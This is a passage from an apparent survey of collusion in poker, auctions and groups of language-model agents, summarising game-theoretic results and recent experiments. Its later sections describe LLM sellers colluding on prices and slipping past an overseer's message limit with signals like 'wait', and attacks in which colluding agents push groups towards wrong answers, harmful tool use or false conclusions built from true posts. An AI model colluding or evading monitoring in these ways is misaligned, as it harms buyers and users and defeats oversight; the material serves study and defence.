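The loss of 0.042 in four-rank Kuhn looks like evidence that collusion fails. To check, we need to know what the same two seats earn when nobody colludes. Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, found a family of exact equilibria for this game. The payoffs depend on a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1/4, which player 2 controls:

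$$u_1=-\frac{1}{24}\left(\frac12+\beta\right),\qquad u_2=-\frac{1}{48},\qquad u_3=\frac{1}{24}(1+\beta).$$

Adding these up for each pair of seats gives:

| Seats | Joint payoff without collusion |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −0.052 to −0.042 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.021 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.021 to 0.031 |

Players 1 and 2 therefore lose at least 0.042 without colluding, and collusion improves their result by between 0 and 0.010. Almost all of their loss comes from acting before player 3. In *Full street simplified three player Kuhn poker*, Billingham (2018) also found that the last player always has the highest expected profit, whatever the size of the pot, in a version where a player holding the lowest card can't bet or call.

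Even the 0.010 involves only a simple change in player 2's betting. Player 2 sets $\beta$ by choosing how often to bet with the two lowest cards. More of these bets shift money from player 1 to player 3 without changing what player 2 earns, so a player 2 who is colluding with player 1 can stop making them.

Player 3 can sometimes choose which opponent takes an extra loss. Suppose player 2 bets a quarter of the time with the lowest card and never with the second lowest. If player 3 bluffs half the time with the lowest card, player 1 bears the extra loss of 0.010. If player 3 bluffs with the second-lowest card instead, player 2 bears it. Player 3 earns the same in both cases. Player 2 can prevent this by betting equally often with both low cards, as long as the others stick to strategies from the family.

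Players normally take turns acting last, so a tester needs values for every seating to find out whether collusion is profitable over a whole session. Carminati and colleagues' three-player benchmarks cover only the seating in which the opponent acts last. Seating can make a large difference. In Szafron and colleagues' equilibria for four-rank Kuhn poker, players 1 and 2 together lose at least 0.042 per hand, while players 2 and 3 together win at least 0.021 even without colluding.

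### An alliance that never leaves equilibrium

*Simplified three player Kuhn poker* (Billingham, 2018) describes an even smaller game in which one player can favour either of the others without reducing their own winnings. The deck has an ace, king, queen and jack, ranked in that order, and the pot starts at 5 chips. Players 1 and 2 must check. Player 3 can then check, in which case the highest card wins, or bet one chip. Player 1 responds first, then player 2.

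In equilibrium, player 3 always bets with the ace and sometimes bluffs with the jack or queen. Player 1 calls only with the ace. Player 2 calls with the ace, and also with the king if player 1 has folded. Suppose player 3 has the jack. There are six equally likely ways to deal the other two players' cards, and bluffing changes the payoffs as follows, compared with checking:

| Player 1's card | Player 2's card | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
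|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ace | King | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Ace | Queen | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| King | Ace | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Queen | Ace | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Queen | King | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| King | Queen | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| **Average** | | **−1/2** | **+1/2** | **0** |

Player 1 does worse because it sometimes folds a king that would have won the pot. Player 3 breaks even on its bluffs, so how often it bluffs doesn't affect its own winnings. If it bluffs only with the jack, any rate from 33% to 40% is compatible with equilibrium. Below that range, player 2 would stop calling with the king, and above it, player 1 would start calling with it.

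| Player 3's ally | Bluffing rate with the jack | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1/3 | −1/24 | −1/24 | +1/12 |
| Player 2 | 2/5 | −1/20 | −1/30 | +1/12 |

These are average profits per hand, compared with showing the cards without betting. Player 1 loses 20% more when player 3 sides with player 2, although the difference is only 1/120 of a chip. Both rows are exact equilibria, so a test for unilateral deviations would find nothing wrong.

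Player 1 has only a limited way to retaliate against an alliance of players 2 and 3. It can call with every king at no cost to itself, which moves 1/60 of a chip from player 3 to player 2. This might cause a quarrel if the allies keep their own winnings, but it does no damage if they pool them, because the money stays within the alliance.

This kind of favouritism works only for some pot sizes, and the player who can do it also depends on the pot. In Billingham's game with betting by all three players, player 2 can do it when the pot is 3, and player 1 can when it is 5. Seats also rotate, so the player outside the alliance will sometimes be able to choose whom to favour.

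### Two results on guts poker

Guts is a poker game with simple betting. Each player antes and looks at their hand, then all players decide at the same time whether to hold or drop. If only one player holds, that player takes the pot and the game ends. If several hold, the best hand takes the pot and each of the other holders must match the amount in it, which creates the pot for the next deal. If everyone drops, the players get new cards and try again.

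Castronova, Chen and Zumbrun (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Guts Poker*, modeled each hand as a random number between 0 and 1. A strategy is then a threshold above which the player holds. With three players, there is an equilibrium in which everyone uses a threshold of $1/\sqrt2$, about 0.707. Castronova and colleagues proved that no strategy guarantees that a player breaks even against two colluders, even if the colluders share no information about their cards.

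If the colluders always use the same threshold, a threshold of 0.707 is the only strategy that guarantees the agent against a loss, so any strategy that was safe against every joint plan would have to be 0.707. But two colluders can beat that threshold if one holds every hand and the other holds only very good ones, so no strategy is safe against every joint plan.

Buck, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Continuous Guts Poker and Numerical Optimization of Generalized Recursive Games*, seem to find the opposite. They searched numerically for a pair of strategies that makes an agent with the 0.707 threshold lose while both colluders at least break even, and found none.

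The two findings are compatible because Castronova and colleagues add the colluders' winnings together, while Buck and colleagues count them separately. We can see the difference with Castronova and colleagues' payoff formulas. Against an agent with a threshold of 0.707, the pair wins the most on a single deal if one colluder always holds and the other uses a threshold of 0.913. If all three repeat these strategies until the game ends, their average results are:

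| Player | Threshold | Average result, in antes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0.707 | −0.17 |
| Colluder who always holds | 0 | +0.82 |
| Cautious colluder | 0.913 | −0.65 |

The pair wins 0.17 antes in total, but the cautious partner loses heavily. If the partner who always holds pays the cautious one 0.74 antes, each makes a profit of about 0.09 antes. They can get the same average result without a payment by tossing a coin before each game to decide who plays which role. Castronova and colleagues point out that alternating roles at random lets every colluder gain. Buck and colleagues' search doesn't rule this out, because it considers one pair of separate strategies at a time.

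The coin toss works only if the partners can trust each other. The cautious partner could switch to 0.707 after losing the toss and break even instead of losing 0.65. The pair's profit would then disappear, since by the formulas all three players would average zero. Two programs with the same owner wouldn't have this problem.

An agent that keeps its threshold at 0.707 also loses at least 0.16 antes more than it has to. Buck and colleagues computed that the colluders' best plan guarantees them only about 0.013 antes against an agent that responds well. In that plan, both colluders use a threshold of 0.68 about 86% of the time. The rest of the time, one always holds and the other uses 0.86.

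Larger coalitions win more. Buck and colleagues estimated the guaranteed profit at 0.065 antes for five colluders and 0.118 for fifteen, approaching about 0.16 as the number grows. To simplify the calculation for larger coalitions, they assumed that all but one of the colluders use the same threshold. They checked this assumption against a fuller calculation for up to five colluders.

A small change to the rules can remove the colluders' advantage. Under the "Weenie rule", if everyone drops, the player with the best hand has to match the pot. Buck and colleagues proved that in the three-player version, an agent with a threshold of $1/\sqrt3$ (about 0.577) never loses on average, however the other two collude. They found the same result numerically for four and five players.

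### What the Pluribus matches tested

Facebook (2019) tested Pluribus in two formats of six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. In the main format, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time. According to Carnegie Mellon University, which developed Pluribus with Facebook, 13 professionals took part, each with career winnings of more than $1 million. In the other format, one professional at a time played 5,000 hands against five copies.

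| Match | Result per 100 hands, in big blinds |
|---|---|
| One Pluribus against five professionals | Pluribus won about 5 |
| Darren Elias against five copies | Elias lost 4.0 (standard error 2.2) |
| Chris Ferguson against five copies | Ferguson lost 2.5 (standard error 2.0) |
| Linus Loeliger against five copies | Loeliger lost 0.5 (standard error 1.0) |

Luck can hide even a large difference in skill over 10,000 hands, so the researchers used a method called AIVAT to correct for it. If Pluribus had a strong hand, for example, AIVAT subtracted an estimate of what that hand was worth. The corrected win rate in the main match had a p-value of 0.021, so luck alone is unlikely to explain it.

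The five copies couldn't deliberately collude. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that Pluribus plays a fixed strategy that doesn't adapt to its opponents, and nobody had trained the copies as a team. Buck and colleagues note that identical strategies are also a poor way to collude in a symmetric zero-sum game, because the lone player can break even by copying them. These matches show how well Pluribus plays against strong individuals, but not what five programs could do to a human if they worked together.

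It is unclear from Facebook's account whether the rules of the main match barred the professionals from colluding, but the design gave them little reason to. They divided a fixed prize of $50,000 according to their performance, so as a group they earned nothing extra by beating Pluribus. A few of them could still have colluded to increase their share at the expense of the other professionals. Everyone started each hand with 10,000 chips, so nobody could build up a partner's stack by losing to them. The line-up also changed from day to day, which made it harder for a fixed group to practise a joint attack.

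Pluribus's win rate of 5 big blinds per 100 hands is good evidence that it beats elite players who are mostly playing for themselves. But the margin is small enough that collusion could erase it. Five colluding opponents would only need to take an extra 0.05 big blinds per hand, together, from Pluribus.

A fixed strategy is also easy to prepare for. To test Pluribus against collusion, an organiser could let two players practise against it together and pay them according to what they jointly win from it. The same two players would then play for themselves, in the same seats and against the same other opponents. If Pluribus did worse when the two colluded, the difference would be an estimate of how much it lost because of their collusion.

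## Auctions: bidding rings and AI bidders

Colluders at an auction take money from the seller, or from the automated agent that runs the sale, rather than from another player as in poker. Bidding rings, groups of bidders who coordinate to lower the price, are a common problem. Marshall and Marx, citing a US government report in *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion*, write that more than half of the criminal restraint-of-trade cases that the Justice Department's antitrust lawyers filed from 1982 to 1988 involved auction markets.

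### One item and two colluders

In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three bidders value an item at 10, 8 and 5. If they all bid their values, the first wins, pays 8 and gains 2. In *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, Ausubel and Milgrom credit William Vickrey with showing in 1961 that bidding one's true value is each bidder's best policy, whatever the others do. A bidder's bid affects whether it wins, but not the price it pays if it does. Bidding below value risks missing a bargain, and bidding above it risks paying more than the item is worth.

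If the first two collude, the second stays out and the price falls from 8 to 5, so the ring gains the 3 that the seller loses. A test of unilateral deviations finds no profitable one, because the second bidder gets zero whether it bids or not. The second bidder therefore needs a share of the gain to benefit from staying out. If the winner pays it 1.5, each of them is 1.5 better off.

The two bidders can also collude without a payment by tossing a coin to decide who stays out. The first bidder's average profit is then 2.5 instead of 2, and the second's is 1.5 instead of 0. The ring's total gain drops to 2, because half the time the item goes to the member who values it less. The seller still gets 5.

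A reserve price, the lowest price the seller will accept, limits the seller's loss to a ring. With a reserve of 7, honest bidders still pay 8 and the ring pays 7, so the seller loses only 1. But the seller has to choose the reserve before seeing any bids, and if nobody values the item at 7 or more, it goes unsold.

Graham and Marshall (1987), in *Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions*, worked out how the best reserve rises with the size of the ring. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best reserve against honest bidders is 1/2, however many there are. If all $N$ bidders belong to the ring, their formula gives

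$$r = \left(\frac{1}{N+1}\right)^{1/N},$$

which is about 0.70 for five bidders. The seller's average revenue is then:

| Reserve | Five honest bidders | Ring of all five | Chance of no sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.672 | 0.484 | 3% |
| 0.70 | 0.639 | 0.582 | 17% |

Raising the reserve recovers about half of what the ring takes, but it costs the seller 0.033 if there is no ring. It also hurts the bidders. Graham and Marshall note that with evenly spread values and fewer than five bidders, a ring of all the bidders does worse against the higher reserve than honest bidders do against the lower one. Rings therefore try to hide. Ring members and auctioneers told Graham and Marshall in interviews that members pretend to compete with each other.

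### Two items and false names

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction extends the second-price rule to several items. The auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total bids and charges each winner $i$ for the harm it causes the others:

$$p_i = (\text{others' best total without } i) - (\text{others' total in the chosen allocation}).$$

A bidder acting alone again does best by bidding honestly. Suppose one bidder values a pair of items at 10 but has no use for only one. Two small bidders each want one item and value it at 3.

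| Small bidders' bids | Who wins | Payments | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | The large bidder | 6 | 6 |
| 10 and 3 | The small bidders | 7 and 0 | 7 |
| 10 and 10 | The small bidders | 0 and 0 | 0 |

A small bidder who raises its bid alone pays 7 for an item worth 3. But if both bid 10, neither pays anything. If either were absent, the best total for the others would still be the 10 they get in the chosen allocation, so each small bidder appears to impose no loss on the others. The ring needs no side payments, and neither member has a reason to cheat, since each gets its item for free. The items also go to bidders who value them at 6 in total, although another allocation would have been worth 10.

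A single bidder who values each item at 3 can do the same with two accounts. An honest bid of 6 for the pair would lose to the large bidder, but if each account bids 10 for a different item, the bidder wins both and pays nothing. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2004) described such false-name bids as a new fraud in internet auctions. A reserve of 3 on each item would remove the profit here, but again the seller would have to guess the right level.

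In a second-price auction for one item, a buyer gains nothing from an extra account, because another bid can only raise the price. Extra accounts can still help buyers get around the rules. Marshall and Marx describe Russian oil and gas lease auctions that required at least two registered bidders. Many of the two-bidder auctions ended after a single bid, and many participants never won a lease. Marshall and Marx conclude that the real bidder had often registered twice or arranged for someone else to register.

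### Choosing a winner and sharing the gain

A ring earns the most when the member with the highest value gets the item, but members may lie about their values. Graham and Marshall's solution for second-price auctions uses a banker from outside the ring:

1. The banker pays every member the same fixed sum.
2. Members privately report their values. The one with the highest report bids that amount in the auction, and the others stay out.
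3. If that member wins for less than the second-highest report, it pays the banker the difference.

In the first example, the winner pays 5 to the seller and 3 to the banker. The winner would have paid the same total of 8 without a ring, so it can't gain by lying. The fixed sum is the ring's expected gain divided by the number of members. The banker breaks even on average, but loses money when an outsider wins.

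*Bidding rings* (McAfee and McMillan, 1992) compares rings that can make side payments with rings that can't. Without payments, the members can do no better than submit identical bids. *Auctions and Bid Rigging* (Hendricks, McAfee and Williams) explains that every member who values the item above the reserve price bids that price, and the seller picks a winner at random. With payments, the ring can first hold its own auction, called a knockout. The winner buys the item at the reserve price and pays each loser an equal share of the difference between that price and the winning knockout bid.

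*A Study of Collusion in First-Price Auctions* (Pesendorfer, 2000) examined school-milk contracts in Florida and Texas, where courts had convicted firms of bid-rigging. One cartel divided the market among its members, while the other also paid members not to bid. Pesendorfer found that both methods are close to optimal if there are enough contracts to share out.

A badly designed knockout can hurt the ring. Hendricks and colleagues describe a ring of stamp dealers in which members who bid more in the knockout could receive a larger share of the gain. Rules like this encourage members to exaggerate their bids, and the ring may then buy items for more than any member thinks they are worth.

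### Why cheating pays in a first-price auction

In a second-price auction, the ring's chosen bidder still bids 10. A partner who breaks the agreement has to bid more than 10 to win, and would then pay 10 for an item it values at 8.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so the ring profits only if its chosen bidder bids less than usual. If that bidder bids 5.10 to beat an outsider's bid of 5, a ring partner who values the item at 8 can bid 5.20 and gain 2.80. Marshall and Marx (2006) prove in *Bidder collusion* that a ring that can only recommend bids can eliminate competition among its members in a second-price auction but not in a first-price one. In a first-price auction, such a ring needs several members to submit bids close together, which gives investigators a pattern to look for.

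The difference matters less if the ring controls its members' bids, because it can then suppress internal competition in both formats. A single owner of several bidding programs has that control, so a first-price format is a better defence against rivals who distrust each other than against such an owner.

First-price auctions have another disadvantage for rings, even those with full control. When the ring bids less, an outsider sometimes wins an item it would otherwise have lost, so the ring loses part of its gain from colluding. Hendricks and colleagues note that this doesn't happen in an ascending auction, where an outsider who wins pays what it would have paid without the ring.

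Rings that meet repeatedly can punish cheats by returning to competitive bidding, or reward members who step aside with a better chance of winning later. In a single auction, the members have to trust each other to pay. Marshall and Marx describe a US timber auction in 1985 where the winner never delivered the logs it had promised its partners. The head of one cheated firm became the government's main witness.

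### What resistance to collusion costs

An auction is group strategy-proof if no coalition can misreport its values in a way that benefits at least one member and harms none. A weaker version rules out only misreports that benefit every member. The second-price auction fails the stricter test. If the two highest bidders value the item at 10 and 8, the second can lower its bid, which reduces the price the first pays and leaves the second no worse off. The auction passes the weaker test if coalition members can't pay each other or choose the winner among themselves at random, because only one of them can win. The VCG auction, which extends the second-price auction to multiple items, fails both tests.

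Neither version covers side payments. A seller can protect its revenue from rings that use them by posting a fixed price of 7 and choosing at random among the bidders who accept. The ring may then pass the item to the member who values it most, but the seller still gets 7.

A seller who posts a fixed price gives up the chance of a higher one. With five bidders and evenly spread values, a posted price of 0.70 earns 0.582 on average whether or not the bidders collude. A second-price auction with a reserve of 0.70 earns the same average if all five collude, but 0.639 if they bid honestly. A seller who cares only about revenue should therefore choose the auction, even though it isn't group strategy-proof.

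Sellers can also make collusion harder by hiding information. If the ring can't tell which member won, the winner could avoid paying its partners. Bidders can communicate through even trivial details, as they did in some US spectrum auctions by using the last three digits of bids worth hundreds of millions of dollars as signals. But Marshall and Marx acknowledge that publishing information can raise revenue when bidders learn from each other about the item's value, and that secrecy helps a corrupt auctioneer cheat. They also expect secrecy to do little against large cartels whose members deal with each other regularly.

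Klemperer (2002) considers ascending auctions very vulnerable to collusion and discusses adding a final sealed-bid stage. The sealed stage lets ring members cheat each other, but the bidder with the highest value may bid too cautiously in it and lose.

### Experiments with language-model traders

The most detailed experiment puts buyers rather than sellers at risk. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) had five language-model sellers trade with five language-model buyers over 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. Each trader could trade one lot per round, at the midpoint between the matched bid and asking price. In most conditions, the sellers could message each other.

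| Sellers and conditions | Average price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| GPT-4.1 without messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| GPT-4.1 with messages, facing both GPT-4.1 and Claude buyers | $91.44 | $603 |
| Three GPT-4.1 and two Claude 3.7 Sonnet, same buyers | $89.37 | $638 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, same buyers | $88.63 | $536 |
| GPT-4.1 with messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 |
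| GPT-4.1 with messages and pressure from the CEO | $96.26 | $378 |
| GPT-4.1 with messages, oversight and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

When sellers could message each other, they openly urged one another to keep asking prices high, and those prices became more alike. But they made no more profit than sellers without messages. Dividing profit by the average margin suggests that they completed about 43 of 150 possible trades, compared with about 80 without messages and 23 under pressure. Buyers lost mainly because fewer trades took place. The price difference is also uncertain, since the 95% confidence intervals with and without messages overlap.

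With five buyers and five sellers, any price from $80 to $100 balances supply and demand, so an average of $96 doesn't prove collusion, even though Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price. In the message, the CEO told sellers that management was tracking the average price of each one's trades and would decommission those with poor margins. After reading that, a seller might hold out for a high price even if it ignored the other sellers.

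Oversight combined a warning with a penalty that limited sellers to five characters per message if the overseer found strong evidence of collusion. Some sellers still tried to coordinate, using arrows or the word "wait". Average prices fell by about $4, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the limit. When the CEO put pressure on sellers, oversight made almost no difference to prices.

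Newer experiments test coordination without messages. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had Gemini agents bid for shares of a resource. Each agent pays its bid and receives a proportional share. If two agents each value the whole resource at 2, they both bid 0.5 in equilibrium and each gain 0.5. If they both bid 0.1, they get the same shares but each gain 0.9, while the seller's revenue falls from 1 to 0.2. The agents moved towards low bids, but their prompt included an explanation of the benefit of lowering bids together and instructions to signal, match and punish, so they were closer to following a plan than discovering one. When prompted to maximise only the current round's profit, they settled on the equilibrium bids.

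Bidders can also lower the seller's revenue without agreeing to collude. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran simulated first-price auctions with 20 language models, each under three different prompts. After controlling for each item's features, they found a correlation of about 0.05 between bids from two copies of the same model and almost none between bids from different models. The seller receives the highest bid, which tends to be lower when bids rise and fall together. The measured effect is small, but a seller could face it even if the bidders' owners didn't know of each other.

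To measure a real ring, a tester could start from the auctions in *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), where language models bid in second-price and ascending auctions with reproducible values and prompts. The tester could run each auction twice, first with every bidder keeping its own profits, then with two bidders who pool their profits and can talk beforehand. The fall in the seller's revenue would measure the ring's effect.

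### Agreement, learning or market power

Hendricks and colleagues distinguish bid-rigging by agreement, which is illegal in many countries, from tacit collusion, which isn't. In tacit collusion, bidders keep prices favourable to themselves without an agreement because each expects the others to retaliate if it competes harder. Prices alone can't show whether bidders are colluding or, if they are, which kind of collusion it is.

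Messages are the most direct evidence of an agreement, but whether they show collusion depends on the topic. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) counts a proposal to buy supplies together as ordinary cooperation and an invitation to change retail prices as collusion. It doesn't count vague complaints about costs as collusion. Agrawal and colleagues also had a language model rate the sellers' private reasoning. Its scores were nearly the same when it repeated the task, which shows that the ratings were consistent but not that they were correct.

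When sellers exchange no messages, a tester can change the conditions that make retaliation worthwhile. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which language-model sellers reached high prices without communicating and mentioned a fear of price wars in their written plans. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how much the sellers cared about the future. Prices were 22% above the competitive level with two patient sellers, 10% above it with one patient and one short-sighted seller, and roughly at the competitive level with two short-sighted sellers. We would expect this pattern if the threat of a future price war kept prices high.

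Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, go further with three tests. Four simulated power generators learned to bid by trial and error, and could see market prices but not each other's bids. The researchers selected three markets with suspiciously high prices and then:

- forced one generator to compete, to see whether the others would punish it and later return to their old bids;
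- retrained the generators with very little memory or concern for the future;
- let the generators take turns choosing their most profitable immediate bid, to see whether early gains would turn into losses.

In two markets, the other generators punished the one that competed, and the punishment disappeared after the retraining. The turn-taking test also gave the pattern expected of collusion. In the third market, prices were high but no generator punished the one that competed, so the likely cause of the high prices was limited transmission capacity, which protected some generators from competition. Market power probably contributed in the first two markets as well, because the generators' bids stayed fairly high even after the retraining. The generators hadn't learned entirely independently, because the networks that evaluated each generator's bids during training could use information about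 the whole market.

An investigator with only past bids can't run such tests. Hendricks and colleagues describe how Porter and Zona (1993) studied highway contracts on Long Island, where the lowest bid wins. Among firms not suspected of collusion, the same factors, such as spare capacity, explained the ranking of both winning and losing bids. Among five suspected cartel members, the losing bids followed a different pattern from the winning ones, which suggests the firms never meant those bids to win.

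## Groups of language-model agents: attacks by colluding members

When language-model agents share a task, colluders among them may want the group to give a wrong answer or do something harmful, whereas bidding rings want a lower price. The agents in such a group may debate a question and vote on it, report to one member who decides, or divide a job among themselves. In most of the attacks below, an attacker has taken over several members by adding secret instructions to their prompts, and the honest members don't know which ones.

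### Why two dissenters can succeed where one fails

Suppose five agents discuss a question and then take a majority vote, and every honest member starts with the right answer. A lone attacker must persuade two honest members to win the vote, while two attackers working together must persuade only one.

Collusion can also make each honest agent easier to convert. Suppose an honest agent believes that every member, including itself, is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and that their mistakes are independent. Its own view gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of its answer. One dissenter brings the odds to even, and a second brings them to 4 to 1 against. If the agent knew that the second dissenter was just copying the first, it would ignore the second and stay undecided.

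If the other two honest members then speak up for the right answer, the odds return to 4 to 1 in its favour. Attackers therefore benefit from discrediting honest members, or from persuading someone before the others have spoken.

### Pushing a group towards a wrong answer

Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *GroupGuard*, put two attackers in groups of five agents that had up to three rounds to answer questions on maths, general knowledge or programming. The attackers could see only the public conversation and could influence the group only through messages. They used three strategies:

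- **False consensus:** they endorse each other's arguments and treat a wrong answer as settled.
- **Targeted suppression:** they attack the credibility of one honest member.
- **Group exclusion:** they reject whatever any honest member proposes.

For comparison, the researchers tested pairs of attackers with no joint strategy. The table shows how often each attack led the group to a wrong answer when all five agents could read each other's messages, averaged over five sets of 100 questions.

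| Attack by two members | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate: confident false statements | 31.6% | 32.4% | 47.4% |
| Separate: disruptive personalities | 28.0% | 32.8% | 26.8% |
| Joint: false consensus | 46.4% | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| Joint: targeted suppression | 42.8% | 50.6% | 47.8% |
| Joint: group exclusion | 43.8% | 43.8% | 54.4% |

On each model, the best joint attack beat the best separate one by 7 to 19 percentage points. Both kinds used two attackers, so the number of attackers alone doesn't explain the difference. But the joint attackers also had different instructions about what to say, and better rhetoric could explain part of their success. The table doesn't include a test with one attacker, so it also can't show how much damage the second one added.

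The researchers also varied which agents could receive messages from each other. With DeepSeek, the joint attacks succeeded 44–48% of the time when each agent received messages from only some of the others, and 54–57% when each received messages from all of them. The 54–57% range should match the DeepSeek column above, but it is 7 to 14 points higher. This unexplained gap is about as large as the apparent benefit of coordination with DeepSeek, so the size of that benefit is uncertain.

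In the paper's defence, an auditor first labels each message as support, questioning or information, and looks for members who support each other and attack outsiders. Suspects then answer multiple-choice questions designed to reveal hostile intent, and the program blocks messages from those who fail. With this defence, DeepSeek groups facing a false consensus answered 94.2% of questions correctly.

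The defence identified attackers with an average accuracy of 71–88%, depending on the model and attack. If accuracy means the share of agents classified correctly, a detector that labelled every agent honest would score 60%, because three of the five agents are honest. The auditor alone scored 63% against false consensus, and adding the questions raised this to 83%. In every average, an existing detector, G-Safeguard, either beat the full defence or came within 2.5 percentage points of it. False accusations were common in some tests. For targeted suppression on programming tasks, 29% of the agents the defence accused were honest.

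*Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of coordination. Groups of agents debate and then take a majority vote, and the attackers always argue for a wrong answer chosen in advance. Independent attackers do this without considering who their allies are. Adaptive attackers read their allies' latest messages, endorse the persuasive arguments and replace the weak ones with new arguments. The researchers also tested collusion that follows a fixed pattern, as in Tao and colleagues' attacks.

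These are averages over three sets of questions:

| Model | Independent attack succeeds | Fixed collusion succeeds | Adaptive collusion succeeds | Correct answers under adaptive attack | The same, with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 36.0% | 37.6% | 39.6% | 56.2% | 80.6% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 67.9% | 74.8% | 80.2% | 17.9% | 60.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 80.3% | 80.2% | 81.8% | 16.9% | 67.9% |

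Adaptive collusion adds 12 points on GPT-5-Nano but only about 4 on Qwen-Plus and 1.5 on GPT-3.5-Turbo. Independent attackers already fooled GPT-3.5-Turbo on 94.5% of the logic questions, which left almost no room for improvement. Most of the damage in this experiment therefore doesn't depend on attackers responding to each other. But the independent attackers all push the same wrong answer, so the comparison doesn't show what they would achieve if each pushed a different one.

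The defence, called STAR, has a language model check every sentence of every message and give a confidence score for each error it finds. If an agent's scores total more than a set threshold, STAR adds corrections to its message and ignores its vote. With STAR, groups answered about 70% of questions correctly under both independent and adaptive attacks, so the extra damage from coordination almost disappeared. STAR beat G-Safeguard in most of the adaptive tests, but on logic questions with GPT-5-Nano, groups scored 41% with STAR and 52% with G-Safeguard.

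STAR's checker also gives the group another opinion on the facts, which might improve its answers even without an attack. A tester could measure this effect by running STAR on a group with no attackers.

### Getting a group to do something harmful

Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *TAMAS*, tested harmful actions in groups of four agents with different jobs, such as a legal group with a researcher, a case analyst, a drafter and a compliance checker. They told two of the agents to work together towards a malicious goal and gave them simulated tools for carrying it out. The attack succeeded only if both used their tools.

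The researchers ran 50 cases with each of ten models. The table shows averages across models for three ways of organising the group, with the range in brackets.

| Who acts next | Both colluders act | At least one acts |
|---|---|---|
| A central orchestrator decides | 4% (2–12%) | 22% (12–30%) |
| Agents take turns in a fixed order | 13% (6–34%) | 34% (18–48%) |
| Each agent hands over to another | 3% (0–8%) | 22% (10–30%) |

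The strict definition of success makes the colluders look weak. If two agents each act 20% of the time, independently of each other, both act in only 4% of cases, but at least one acts in 36%. With fixed turns, both acted in 13% of cases, so the colluders tended to act in the same cases. They may have been coordinating, or some tasks may have been easier to sabotage. Testing two compromised agents that have the same instructions but don't know about each other would help separate these explanations.

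With Llama-3.1-8B and fixed turns, both colluders reportedly act in 34% of cases, but at least one acts in only 20%. At least one of these figures is also wrong, unless the two columns count different things.

A lone saboteur succeeded much more often, in 44–47% of cases on average. But it only had to mislead the group or make the task fail, so the result doesn't show that one attacker is more dangerous than two. An agent that relied only on persuading the others never succeeded. Kavathekar and colleagues suggest that current models resist pure persuasion, but they tested only a single persuader at a time, and several who confirmed each other's claims might do better. The study compares ways of organising a group and doesn't test a defence against colluders.

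### Misleading with true statements

Colluding agents can mislead using only true statements. In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built attacks from real social-media posts about six news events. A team of language-model agents selects true information, arranges it to suggest a false conclusion, tests the result on a simulated reader, and revises it. Fake accounts then publish the pieces as if they were independent reports.

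One attack used posts about Ahmed Merabet, a police officer killed in the 2015 shooting at the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. The posts said he had been patrolling near the building and was the first to confront the gunmen. An analyst agent concluded he was the first person killed, although the gunmen had already killed journalists inside.

The researchers tested 14 models as analysts. On average, the proprietary models accepted the false claim 74.4% of the time and the open-weight models 70.6%. Claude 3 Haiku accepted it most often, at 91.5%, and Claude 4.5 Haiku least often, at 42.4%. In tests with one model on one event, the attack worked best with 11 to 15 posts. Fewer posts gave too little evidence for the false story, and more posts introduced contradictions.

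Checking the analysts' conclusions didn't solve the problem. When five analysts voted, the majority endorsed the false claim in more than 60% of cases, and so did a separate AI judge. Voting corrects mistakes that only a minority makes, but here the analysts had all read the same misleading feed.

When a single agent prepared the posts instead of a team, the success rate on one event fell from 77.0% to 26.8%. This shows that a specialised team prepares better attacks, but not that several accounts are more convincing than one. Publishing the same posts in the same order from a single account could test this. The researchers discuss possible defences but don't test any. STAR would probably miss this attack because it checks for false sentences.

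### Measuring collusion by regret

Nakamura and colleagues, whose hospital simulation came up earlier, also look for collusion that nobody asked for. Their agents share a task with a known scoring rule, such as dividing software tickets among engineers. If $x$ is the agents' combined choice, $x^*$ the best combination and $F$ the group's total reward, the group's shortfall, or overall regret, is

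$$F(x^*)-F(x).$$

The researchers also calculate each agent's unilateral gain $\delta_i$, as in ordinary exploitability. The coalition's advantage is the outsiders' average $\delta_i$ minus the members' average. If each outsider could have gained 3 and each member 1, the coalition's advantage is 2.

The two measures can give different results. Under mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, $\delta_i$ is zero for both players, but the overall regret is 0.8. Neither measures how much a coalition could gain from its best joint deviation.

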